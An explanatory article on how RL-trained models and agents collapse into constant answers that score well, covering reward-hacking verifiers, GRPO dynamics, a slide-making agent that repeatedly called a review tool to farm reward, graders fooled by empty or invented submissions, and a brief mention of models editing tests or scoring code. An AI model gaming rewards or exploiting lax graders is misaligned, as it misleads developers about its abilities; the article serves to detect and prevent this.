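# Constant-Answer Policies: How Evaluations and Reinforcement-Learning Rewards Detect and Prevent Them

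## What is a constant-answer policy, and why can it score well?

A constant-answer policy gives the same answer, or an answer from the same category, whatever the input. Examples include a spam filter that lets every message through and a medical test that always comes back negative. Such policies matter in machine learning because developers use scores to judge models, and a policy that ignores its input can still score well. This matters more when the score also guides training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts toward whatever scored well.

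Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, encountered this problem while training a language model to check mathematical reasoning one step at a time. Given a problem, the reasoning so far and one new step, the checker wrote an analysis and then a verdict on whether the step was correct. To label the steps without human graders, the researchers had the solving model continue from each step 16 times. Their simplest rule labelled a step correct if at least one continuation reached the right final answer. Under this lenient rule, 70.2% of the labels were "correct" with their smaller model. The checker received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise, so it could score well by answering "correct" most of the time. In early experiments, training degenerated for this reason.

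They then made the two labels equally common in the training data and compared checkers trained with and without this balancing. They tested the checkers on ProcessBench, a benchmark of worked solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step. On its grade-school problems, a larger checker trained on unbalanced data scored 94.0% on solutions with right final answers, against 64.5% for its balanced counterpart. On solutions with wrong final answers, it scored 31.5%, against 59.5%. It still found some errors, so its policy leaned strongly toward "correct" but was not fully constant. The imbalance need not be large to have this effect. A different labelling rule gave only 56.5% "correct" labels with the smaller model, and under that type of rule the larger checker's average ProcessBench score still fell from 60.5 to 47.9 without balancing.

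### Terms

A *policy* is the model's rule for responding. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) defines it formally as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. A constant-answer policy is one whose answer doesn't depend on the prompt. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the model at a task, here one analysis with its verdict. The *reward* is the number that training assigns to a rollout. A *metric*, such as accuracy, summarizes the results over a whole set of tasks in one number. The *base rate* of a label is its share of the answer key, which is 70.2% for "correct" in the first case above.

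A task's *environment* consists of the actions the model can take and the context that determines their effects, such as a file system or a simulated website. This description comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. The grader, which scores the model's attempt, may be a fixed program, such as a unit test, or a *learned judge*, a model whose verdict serves as the score or the reward. The checker in *STEPWISER* became a learned judge after its training, when the researchers used its verdicts to accept or reject another model's reasoning steps.

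*Reward hacking* means earning high reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a gap between the true objective, which nobody can compute directly, and the proxy used in training. Hacking occurs when optimisation moves the model toward outputs that score well on the proxy but worse on the objective. A model that drifts into a constant answer during training fits this definition. When a researcher runs a constant answer on purpose to see what it would score, it is a control rather than reward hacking.

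### The expected score of a constant answer

Suppose a policy always gives the answer *a*. Let p(y) be the base rate of the true label y, and r(a, y) the score for answering *a* when the truth is y. The expected score per item is then

E[score of always answering a] = Σ_y p(y) · r(a, y).

The tasks and the scoring rule determine every term in this sum, so it doesn't depend on what the model can do. The designer chooses both and can compute the sum before running any model.

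A *trivial baseline* is a policy with no task skill, such as a constant, random, empty or do-nothing one. The *floor score* is the highest score that any trivial baseline reaches, and it is at least the maximum of the sum above over all answers *a*. Random guessing does not raise the floor in expectation, because a random guesser's expected score is an average of the scores of the constant answers it draws from. An empty response might raise it if a badly written grader accepts it, so the formula gives only a lower bound.

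Under accuracy, r is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the sum reduces to the base rate of *a*. The best constant answer is therefore the most common label. For example, a verifier, a model that labels solutions as correct or incorrect, might be tested on 1,000 solutions, of which 700 are correct and 300 incorrect.

| Policy | Correct solutions labelled rightly | Incorrect solutions labelled rightly | Accuracy |
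|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 0.70 |
| Verifier, right on 65% of each class | 455 of 700 | 195 of 300 | 0.65 |
| Coin flip (expected) | 350 of 700 | 150 of 300 | 0.50 |
| Always "incorrect" | 0 of 700 | 300 of 300 | 0.30 |

The verifier scores lower on accuracy than a policy that always answers "correct", even though it catches 195 bad solutions and the constant policy catches none. Relative to that policy, the verifier gains a point for each bad solution it catches and loses a point for each good solution it rejects. It rejects 245 good solutions, so it finishes 50 points behind. If it were equally accurate on good and bad solutions, it would have to be right more than 70% of the time to outscore the constant policy.

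If only accuracy counts, the constant answer is the best use of this verifier's evidence. Of the 440 solutions it marks "incorrect", 195 (44%) are incorrect. A flagged solution is still more likely to be correct than incorrect, so overruling every flag raises the score. But a flagged solution has a 44% chance of being wrong, compared with 30% before the flag, and accuracy doesn't measure how useful that is to anyone deciding which solutions to recheck.

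The figures from *STEPWISER* show the same pattern. If 70% of solutions had right final answers and 30% had wrong ones, the weighted average of the two accuracies on grade-school problems would be 63% for the balanced checker and 75% for the biased one. Always answering "correct" would score 70%, more than the balanced checker. These averages are calculated from the published figures, and ProcessBench is stricter than the example because it requires the checker to locate the error.

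A constant answer can earn a high expected score because its label is common, or because the scoring rule rewards that answer regardless of the truth. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies models that must decide whether a Python function has a bug. The model can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can check, or it can answer "correct", which no test can confirm. The reward is a fixed amount b for every "correct" answer, so always answering "correct" earns b per function at any base rate, even when every function has a bug.

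Meteorologists have used the same expected value for decades. In *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, Taggart and Loveday (2026) call a score equitable if every fixed forecast has the same expected score when outcomes follow their long-run frequencies. Accuracy is equitable only when all labels are equally common.

### The forms it takes

The most common constant-answer policy gives every input the same label. In the *STEPWISER* case, the favoured label was "correct". In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had more wrong solutions than right ones in their data, and a verifier trained on it tended to label everything "False". They called this reward hacking and balanced the data before training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which covers models that grade their own responses against a checklist, uses the name "always-yes collapse" for a verifier that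 passes nearly every response on every item. A judge that writes a new analysis each time but always ends with "correct" is also following a constant-answer policy.

When the output is free text, the constant answer can be a stock passage. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a paper on training against a learned judge of human preferences, gives examples of hacked responses from general dialogue. Two of them come close to a fixed text, opening with nearly the same apology and refusal. The paper's comment on the first describes such responses as overly cautious.

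An agent, a model that acts through tools, can follow a constant-answer policy by repeating one action or taking none. Barber and Denain explain that tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, use some tests that fail before the repair and should pass after it, and others that already pass and should keep passing. A grader that ran only the tests that already pass would give full marks to an agent that edited nothing.

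The last form of constant-answer policy is to decline every question. Yang and colleagues score a solver +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so a policy that always abstains scores 0. That beats any solver that answers everything and gets fewer than half right. Abstention raises its own difficulties because "I don't know" is sometimes the answer a designer wants.

### Tampering and intent

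All these policies leave the scorer alone, unlike some other reward hacks. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes the evaluation organisation METR on models that modified the tests or scoring code, or got hold of the answer used to check their work. Wang and colleagues classify rewriting tests and tampering with rewards separately, as cases where the model alters the medium through which oversight operates. Locking the test files and isolating the machine can stop an agent from changing its own grade, but neither measure stops a constant answer from scoring well, because the scorer is working exactly as its designer wrote it. The fault lies in the choice of tasks or in the scoring rule.

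A constant answer also requires no intention to cheat. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), a paper on language models for protein sequences, includes a dummy classifier that finds the most frequent label in the training data and outputs it for every test sequence. The classifier has no motive, but its score still benefits from any imbalance in the labels. Reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviour in a trained model simply because its updates favour high-scoring rollouts. Some models may also represent the grader as something to exploit, but the validity of a test does not depend on whether they do. NIST takes this position on cheating in evaluations generally. For measurement, it considers whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

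### Two harms

The first harm is to measurement, because a score can suggest skill that the model lacks. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) tested whether pictures of a person's eating environment can predict that person's answers, on a five-point scale, to six questions about changing eating habits. On one question, the method reached 30.0% accuracy, compared with 22.5% for random guessing and 39.3% for always giving the most frequent answer. The constant answer also did better on a second question (27.2% to 23.3%), though the method did better on the other four and on average (40.1% to 34.0%). A comparison with random guessing alone would have hidden both failures. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a test of emotion recognition in speech, reports scores for both random guessing and the majority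 guess, and treats the majority guess as the highest score possible from label frequencies alone.

The second harm is to the model, which can lose a skill it had before training. Bottman and Oblomkov started from a code model that called 80% of correct programs correct. In one run they trained it only on buggy programs, so "buggy" was always the right verdict. After 10 steps it gave that verdict on 92% of held-out buggy programs, which on its own would look like rapid progress. By step 30 it called none of the correct programs correct.

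"Remove" may be too strong in some cases. In the same paper, the researchers trained other models on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules, and some of those models ended up answering "derivable" on nearly every puzzle. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the starting model's internal activations to predict whether the goal followed. When they applied it to ten of the collapsed models, it still ranked a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. The models still represented the distinction, but their answers no longer reflected it, so a user who sees only the answers is no better off than if the distinction had been removed.

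### How group-relative training uses the reward

Many training runs in this literature use group-relative training, usually called GRPO. For each task the model produces several rollouts, four in *STEPWISER* and eight in *Honesty Is a Race*. The grader scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score. (The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The weight update then makes rollouts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If three of four verdicts match the label, the average is 0.75, so each matching rollout gets +0.25 and the other gets −0.75.

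The reward in such a run usually depends only on the final answer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) defines a model's success probability on a problem as the total probability of all responses that the verifier accepts, and each update tends to increase that total. When only two verdicts are possible, the accepted responses include some that reached the right label without examining the solution, and these earn the same reward as careful analyses.

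## Why does training settle on one answer and stay there?

A single change to a model's weights, such as one that makes it answer A more often, can raise its reward on many tasks at once.

Suppose every task has two possible answers, A and B, and the policy ignores the input and answers A with probability s. Let π be the base rate of A. The policy is right with probability s on tasks whose answer is A and with probability 1 − s on the others, so its expected reward is

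J(s) = πs + (1 − π)(1 − s).

Training adjusts weights rather than probabilities. Here the only weight is the logit, θ = ln(s/(1 − s)), which can take any value while s stays between 0 and 1. J changes with s at the rate 2π − 1, and s changes with θ at the rate s(1 − s). The gradient is therefore

dJ/dθ = s(1 − s)(2π − 1).

The factor 2π − 1 depends only on the task set and determines which answer training pushes the policy towards. The factor s(1 − s), which depends only on the policy, is largest when the policy gives both answers equally often and shrinks towards zero as it approaches always giving the same one.

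At π = 0.7 the gradient is 0.4 · s(1 − s), which is 0.1 at s = 0.5, 0.036 at s = 0.9 and about 0.004 at s = 0.99. It is positive everywhere, so the policy keeps moving toward always answering A. As it does, its expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and a reward curve would show steady improvement. At π = 1, as in the run above that used only buggy programs, the gradient is two and a half times as large.

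When A is the correct answer on half the tasks (π = 0.5), the expected gradient is zero whatever the policy's probability s of answering A. Always answering A earns an average reward of 0.5, and so does flipping a coin. Balancing the labels therefore stops training from favoring A, but it doesn't correct a policy that already answers A 90% of the time. A batch that happens to contain more A tasks than B tasks can still push s up, and because the steps shrink near the extremes, a policy that drifts there tends to stay.

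### Why the shared tendency comes first

A real model can also use the input. We can represent this with a second weight, w, on a piece of evidence x that equals +1 when it points to A and −1 when it points to B, so the logit becomes θ + wx. If the evidence points to the right answer on a share q of the tasks, the gradient in w at w = 0 is s(1 − s)(2q − 1).

The two weights grow at rates that depend on how often each one is right. In the earlier worked example, the verifier was right on 65% of solutions, and 70% of the solutions were correct. The weight on its evidence would therefore grow at a relative rate of 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the weight on the base rate. If the evidence were right 90% of the time, its weight would grow at 0.8, twice as fast as the base rate's. But the base rate is available from the first batch, while a language model often has to reason its way to evidence that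 accurate. Until the reasoning works, q stays near 0.5 and w barely changes.

Every task teaches the model that A is usually right, so updates from different tasks add up. Only a few tasks teach it that a particular input calls for B, and if it can't yet tell those tasks from similar ones with the opposite answer, their updates cancel. Learning the shared tendency first matters because both gradients contain the factor s(1 − s), where s is the probability of answering A. Once that tendency has pushed s close to 1, the model also stops learning to tell the inputs apart.

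Supervised learning shows a similar order. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks learning from labelled examples go through an early phase in which their outputs match the overall distribution of labels and ignore the input. For linear networks with bias terms and suitably symmetric data, they proved that this constant component has the largest singular value in the input-output correlation. These networks learn components with larger singular values faster. Convolutional networks trained on images of handwritten digits went through the same phase even without bias terms, because the images resemble one another. When the researchers rearranged the images so that different classes had nothing in common, the phase disappeared. People who learned a version of the task over three days showed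 a similar early bias.

The phase is temporary in those networks. A label tells the network the right answer even when the network gave that answer almost no probability, so the network still gets an error signal. Also, under squared error, the best constant output is the average label, which would be 70% A in the example above rather than 100%. In reinforcement learning, however, the reward pushes s all the way to 1, and the model learns only about answers it samples.

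### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly what GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of G rollouts are right, the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The update on that task equals σ times the direction from the average wrong rollout to the average right one. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so its multiplier is σ² instead. Since σ is never more than 0.5, dividing by it always makes the update larger, and by the largest factor when nearly all rollouts in the group get the same reward.

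In the two-answer model, tasks with answer A push the logit up and tasks with answer B push it down by the same amount. For very large groups, the drift is (2π − 1) · s(1 − s) without division, as before, and (2π − 1) · √(s(1 − s)) with division. The drift with division shrinks more slowly as s approaches 1. The values below are for π = 0.7.

| s | Expected reward | Drift without division | Drift with division, very large groups | Drift with division, groups of 8 |
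|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.186 |
| 0.9 | 0.660 | 0.036 | 0.120 | 0.084 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 0.0040 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.6996 | 0.0004 | 0.013 | 0.0011 |

Between s = 0.5 and s = 0.99, the push falls 25-fold without division and only fivefold with it. Division slows the fall much less in groups of 8, where the push falls 18-fold because most groups at s = 0.99 contain no disagreement to amplify. The push at s = 0.99 is still about three times as large as it would be without division in groups of the same size.

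Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe the same change as a change of objective. A plain policy-gradient method maximizes the average of p, the probability of a right answer on each question. GRPO maximizes roughly the average of arcsin √p, and fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers maximizes roughly the average of log p. They point out that a sufficiently flexible policy has the same optimum under all three, which is to answer every question correctly.

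A policy with a single shared tendency is less flexible, so the choice of objective can affect where it settles. Under the arcsine objective, its best value is still s = 1. Under the logarithm, it would maximize π · ln s + (1 − π) · ln(1 − s), which peaks at s = π, so it would settle at answering A 70% of the time. It stays away from s = 1 because the logarithm falls without limit as success on the B tasks approaches zero. This result follows from the formulas for the simplest case and doesn't show that a language model trained this way would avoid collapse. A policy that answers A on a random 70% of tasks also hasn't learned anything about the input.

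Experimental evidence suggests that the division encourages extreme answers. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of random outcomes. Standard GRPO produced extremely overconfident predictions, while GRPO without the division stayed well calibrated, as did PPO and RLOO. That task differs from choosing a label, though, and removing the division would not reverse the drift in the table, because the drift's direction comes from 2π − 1. Removing the division also has a drawback. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run over 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised success on the hardest prompts, where the version without the division stalled.

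### Zero-variance groups

If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every rollout's advantage (its reward relative to the group's average) is zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update. This is a zero-variance group. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group is mixed, meaning that it contains both right and wrong rollouts. If each of G independent rollouts is right with probability p, it is

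P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With 8 rollouts, 99.2% of groups are mixed at p = 0.5. The share falls to about 7.7% at p = 0.99 and about 0.8% at p = 0.999.

The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p. A policy that answers A with probability 0.99 is right 99% of the time on A tasks and 1% of the time on B tasks, and in both cases only 7.7% of groups are mixed. So the tasks it gets wrong provide a training signal as rarely as the tasks it gets right. With π = 0.7, B tasks make up 30% of the total, and the policy fails on nearly all of them while receiving almost no signal from those failures.

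The few groups that remain mixed don't help much either. Suppose one rollout in a group of 8 answers B. Its advantage is about +2.6 on a B task and −2.6 on an A task. A policy that ignores the input produces these stray B answers at the same rate on both kinds of task, so training discourages seven of them for every three it encourages. The policy keeps answering A because few groups provide any signal, and most of that signal favours A.

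*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses a related process, in which training comes to favour one of several correct solutions to the same problem. A more likely solution is sampled more often, receives more reinforcement and becomes even more likely. A solution whose probability falls far below 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts, rarely appears in the sample and has little chance of recovering. In a small simulation that started with all answers equally likely, GRPO settled arbitrarily on one of the correct answers. Training can lose good solutions this way, which is a different problem from answering every question the same way, but the sampling threshold applies to any rare answer.

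Zero-variance groups are also common in healthy runs. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of 8 would have zero variance. Resampling from the recorded attempts gave a figure within two percentage points of that. These groups are common in Big-Math because many of its problems are very easy or very hard for the model.

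*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how the share of zero-variance groups, in which every answer earns the same reward, can grow during training with binary rewards. As the model improves, it gets easy problems right on every attempt, while it still gets the hardest ones wrong every time. The model learns only from the problems in between, and this band narrows from both ends. The reward curve then flattens, which can look as if the model has learned all it can. Verma calls this advantage collapse and recommends logging the share of zero-variance groups from the first step, split into all-right and all-wrong.

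Two of Verma's runs show why the share needs careful reading. In the first, the task was far too hard for the model, and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Every answer in every group was wrong, so the model could not have learned anything. In the second, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, and about 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma had drafted the decision to stop the run before finding that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48 and that the model was learning steadily. These are one practitioner's accounts of individual runs, but they agree with the formula.

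A policy that had collapsed to the more common of two answers would leave a different pattern. About 70% of its groups would be entirely correct and 30% entirely wrong, matching the split in the answer key, however hard the individual tasks were. Its reward would level off near 0.7, and the average alone would not distinguish it from a mediocre solver that had stopped improving.

### An agent that only reviewed its slides

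In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) document a collapse of this kind in an agent. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make business presentations with 14 tools for web research, outlining, creating and editing slides, reviewing the deck and finishing. Each episode lasted up to 35 turns. The reward for each turn was the change in the deck's quality score plus a small adjustment: +0.01 for a successful action, +0.1 for successfully finishing, and −0.02 for a failed action. During training, the penalty was 2.0 for output that the program couldn't parse and 1.0 for a failed tool call.

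The training runs used GRPO with only two rollouts per group. The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting behaviour, was set to zero. The main run used 48 example presentations and lasted 1,000 steps.

| Training steps | Average reward | Behaviour at saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | |
| 100–149 | −0.933 | |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | Step 200: quality 0.724, finished 95.8% of decks |
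| 250–299 | −0.375 | Step 300: two useful actions, then 33 reviews |
| 350–399 | −0.125 | |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | Step 1,000: 35 reviews in 35 turns, no slides |

The reward rose through most of the collapse. At step 200 the agent was better than the model it started from, which had a quality score of 0.544 and finished 70.8% of decks. By step 300 the agent's quality score and completion rate were both zero, yet its average reward was higher than before. It had settled on calling `review_deck`, a tool that reported success whatever state the deck was in, and 35 calls earned a reward of 0.35.

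The paper gives three causes: the missing KL penalty, the groups of two, and the +0.01 bonus, which made risk-free tools a local optimum. It also reports a misread warning sign. At step 300 the reward still varied a good deal, and the team took this for healthy diversity. Testing the checkpoint showed that the variation came from leftover behaviour of the original model.

A finished deck of the quality reached at step 200, made in about 22 successful turns, would have earned roughly 1.0 under the step rewards, almost three times as much as the constant action of reviewing forever. Training can therefore settle on a constant answer even when skilled behaviour earns more reward, provided that the constant answer is easier and safer to reach.

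The +0.01 bonus may also have mattered less than the penalties. The highest training reward in the late stages was exactly 0.000, which the paper attributes to successful reviews, although the stated bonus should have put those slightly above zero. A failed call lowered the reward by 1.0, so never failing was a large improvement on the agent's early behavior. Groups of two would have strengthened this incentive. After division by the standard deviation, the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 1.0. The update therefore reflects how often an action earns the higher reward, not by how much. This favors a tool that never fails over tools that sometimes do.

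The paper recommends penalizing calls to tools that only report status, or reducing the reward for each successive call. It leaves larger groups and a KL penalty to future work, so the run doesn't show which of the three causes was decisive.

### What entropy bonuses, larger groups and skipping can do

An entropy bonus adds a reward for keeping the policy's choices spread out. In the two-answer model, a bonus of weight τ changes the gradient to

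s(1 − s) · [(2π − 1) − τθ],

and the policy comes to rest at θ = (2π − 1)/τ. At π = 0.7, a weight of 0.1 leaves it answering A about 98% of the time, with 13.5% of groups of 8 mixed. A weight of 0.2 leaves it at 88%, with 64% mixed. The bonus depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it still acts when every rollout in a group earns the same reward. On a balanced task set it also supplies the missing restoring force, since its resting point there is s = 0.5. A KL penalty works in much the same way, except that it pulls towards the starting model.

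Neither term trains the model to distinguish between inputs. When labels are unbalanced, the entropy bonus only weakens the model's preference for the more common answer, and the randomness it preserves includes wrong answers. In language models, the bonus usually applies to individual tokens. Lochab and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that a model can remain uncertain about tokens even as its final solutions narrow to a small set.

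Larger groups make a rare answer more likely to appear. At s = 0.99, half of all groups are mixed once each has 69 rollouts, and at s = 0.999 that takes 693. The group size needed also rises quickly for tasks that are merely hard. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the update from a very large group takes 11 rollouts when the model succeeds half the time, and 69 when it succeeds 5% of the time. In the slide-making run, using more than two rollouts would at least have let the size of a reward difference affect the update. But a larger group only measures the pull more accurately. If 70% of the labels are A, the pull is still towards A, and in the table above it is stronger for very large groups than for groups of 8.

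The third measure is to discard zero-variance groups and sample more tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, calls this dynamic sampling. It keeps tasks that provide no signal from diluting the batch. Verma recommends it when the share of zero-variance groups is climbing, but warns that the discarded rollouts still use compute. For a collapsed policy with s = 0.999, the trainer would have to generate about 125 groups of 8, or 1,000 rollouts, to find one mixed group. Xia and colleagues point out that methods of this kind cannot create a signal if the model's chance of success on a task is effectively zero.

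Skipping could even speed up a collapse. A and B tasks are equally likely to produce mixed groups, so the refilled batch keeps the answer key's 70:30 split. In the two-answer model with groups of 8, the average push towards A per retained group is 0.19 at s = 0.5 and still 0.13 at s = 0.999. Without skipping, the push per group would have fallen to 0.001 by then, so refilling the batch removes a slowdown that would otherwise have slowed the collapse. These figures are calculated for an input-blind policy, and real runs may differ. Skipping is more useful with balanced labels, because the pushes towards A and B cancel on average and the retained groups reinforce the use of any evidence that separates one input from another.

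## How can a constant-answer policy be detected?

A single answer rarely shows that a policy has collapsed. When a verifier labels a sound solution "correct", we can't tell from the label whether the verifier examined the solution. The average reward doesn't help much either, since it rose through most of the slide-making agent's collapse. Detection depends on comparing many answers with one another and with the answer key, and on knowing what reward a policy with no skill would earn, which designers can find out before training.

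### Trivial baselines before training

To find the floor score, a designer runs policies with no skill through the same grader that will score the model, because the scoring formula leaves out the grader's parsing rules, default values and bugs. A suite for one environment could include the following policies.

1. Submit each constant answer on every task. For the 1,000 solutions in the earlier example, this gives 0.70 for "correct" and 0.30 for "incorrect". Programming tasks have constants too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that random negative inputs reveal nothing about a program for ReLU, a function that returns zero for every negative number. A program that always returned zero would pass.
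2. Submit random answers in the proportions of the answer key, several times over. The expected accuracy in the example is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, with a standard deviation of about 0.015 between runs. Random answers matter most when a benchmark gives credit if any of several attempts succeeds. With four attempts per task, the best constant answer still earns 0.70, but random answers earn 0.92.
3. Submit an empty string, and then a file in the right format with nothing in it. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, includes tasks whose expected answer is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that its judge model accepted an empty reply on these.
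4. Run an agent that ends each episode without taking any action.
5. Run an agent that returns everything it can, such as every possible answer or the whole database. It will pass wherever the grader only searches the reply for the right string.
6. Run the model with the decisive input removed. A verifier would receive the problem but not the proposed solution, so any score above the best constant would have to come from clues elsewhere in the task.

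Prompting a model with the reduced tasks may underestimate how useful these clues are. A model that has not been trained on these tasks cannot use the fact that, for example, most of the geometry solutions in the set are wrong, but it would soon learn to do so during reinforcement learning. Training a model on the reduced tasks gives a better estimate of what a full run could exploit.

The suite also needs at least one submission known to be correct, because otherwise a low floor might only mean that the grader rejects everything. It needs a fabricated submission too, as Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) show in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They tested the grader of their own earlier benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents fetch pages of trade records from a mock service, remove duplicates and submit the result. An empty record file with tidy accompanying data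 scored 0.648. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records, because the grader checked the submission's form but did not compare its values with the correct ones. On the published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for two leading models.

For agents, the suite can include fixed rules such as "always retry" and "always skip". Zhang and colleagues recommend running these in advance to check that the agent's choices vary and that different choices lead to different scores. In one version of their environment, the model decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault. The three models they tested never skipped in 120 episodes. Retrying carried no penalty, so the environment could not measure how well a model made this decision. When the researchers limited the number of requests, the models sometimes skipped, but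 the "always retry" rule still produced a larger difference between the two test conditions than any of the models did.

These checks take little compute, and only the baseline with the decisive input removed requires a model. One full audit of three benchmarks makes no model calls and finishes in seconds, though each benchmark needed between 111 and 196 lines of its own code.

### The do-nothing agent on τ-bench

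τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's rules. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, which for these tasks is simply the database as it was at the start.

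In an audit published in July 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. Doing nothing is in effect a constant answer, with a base rate of 38% on the airline tasks. An agent that copies the entire database into its reply passes another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, where the grader searches the reply for text from the database. The paper also gives a figure of 40% for listing every possible answer, but this seems to include the 38% for doing nothing, so listing answers probably adds only 2%.

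An agent based on GPT-4o passed 17 or 18 of the 50 airline tasks (35%), three points below the floor, but this doesn't prove it had no skill. It might have handled 17 real bookings and failed every request it should have refused, or its successes might have been mostly refusals. Neither the total score nor its difference from the floor is enough to tell which happened. To distinguish these cases, a results table could give the agent's score separately for the 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent passes and the 31 that it fails.

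For each subset of tasks, a good report would therefore print the floor score beside every model's score, name the baseline that set it, and add the model's score on the tasks where that baseline fails. Pooling τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks would have given a floor of about 16% and hidden the much higher airline floor. Published benchmarks often leave this information out. SWE-Lancer, BIRD and Cybench, three of the ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed, reported no results for trivial agents.

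In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that an empty sequence of actions passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, because these five require neither a database change nor any particular output. The earlier figure of 6.0% corresponds to about seven tasks, and the difference may come from a stricter definition of doing nothing or from changes to the task files. Their result does not cover the airline tasks, where the problem was largest. Despite this result, they mark the "null floor" check as a pass on their summary card for τ-bench, because they observed no credit for the form of an output alone. Reporting the 4.3% floor on the card would have been more informative than a pass mark.

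It is unclear whether later versions fixed the problem. The README of *tau2 bench*, the code repository for τ-bench's successors, reports more than 75 task fixes, such as removing incorrect expected actions and repairing impossible constraints, but its summary doesn't mention agents that do nothing. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems, and HAL offers the other 26 as a cleaned set. These problems include wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, and ambiguous descriptions. A task with an impossible request and a correct key has none of them, so a do-nothing agent may still pass part of the cleaned set.

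Sierra's *tau3-bench*, the newest version, has 375 tasks across four domains. According to *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial explorer of its task files, cases with no possible fix "add ACTION reward". If this means the agent must take a specific step, such as transferring the customer to a human, a do-nothing agent would fail those cases. That would be a sensible repair, but the note is only a hint, and nobody appears to have published a do-nothing score for either successor. Anyone with the task files could quickly produce one by grading an empty episode for every task.

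### Checks during training

Once training starts, the designer can compare the model's answers with the answer key class by class. The table below shows this comparison for four policies on the same 1,000 solutions, of which 700 are correct. The verifier and the constant policy come from the earlier example. A third policy ignores the solutions and answers "correct" at random 70% of the time.

The fourth policy's labels depend only on the topic: it labels every algebra solution "correct" and every geometry solution "incorrect". Suppose 700 of the solutions are in algebra, 560 of them correct, and 300 are in geometry, 140 of them correct. Recall for a class is the share of its members that the policy labels correctly.

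| Policy | Share answered "correct" | Accuracy | Recall, correct solutions | Recall, incorrect solutions | Accuracy if only 30% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 56% | 0.65 | 65% | 65% | 0.65 |
| Always "correct" | 100% | 0.70 | 100% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Random, 70% "correct" | 70% | 0.58 | 70% | 30% | 0.42 |
| Constant within topic | 70% | 0.72 | 80% | 53% | 0.61 |

Answer frequencies are the easiest thing to log, and they don't require an answer key. In a collapse, the share of one answer climbs towards 100%. For an agent, we can count actions instead, which would have exposed the slide-making agent by step 300. But a policy can match the expected frequencies without examining the solutions. The random policy and the topic policy both answer "correct" exactly 70% of the time, the same share as in the answer key, while the verifier, the only one of the four policies that examines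 the solutions, answers "correct" 56% of the time. An alarm that compared frequencies with the base rate would flag the verifier and miss the random and topic policies.

Recall for each class is more informative, because in a collapse it approaches 100% for the favoured class and falls towards zero for the others, even if overall accuracy is still rising. The sum of the recalls is also a simple test for policies that ignore their input. Such a policy gives each answer at the same rate whatever the correct answer is, so its recalls add up to 100% on average, however many classes there are. The constant policy's recalls (100% and 0%) and the random policy's (70% and 30%) both add up to 100%, while the verifier's add up to 130%.

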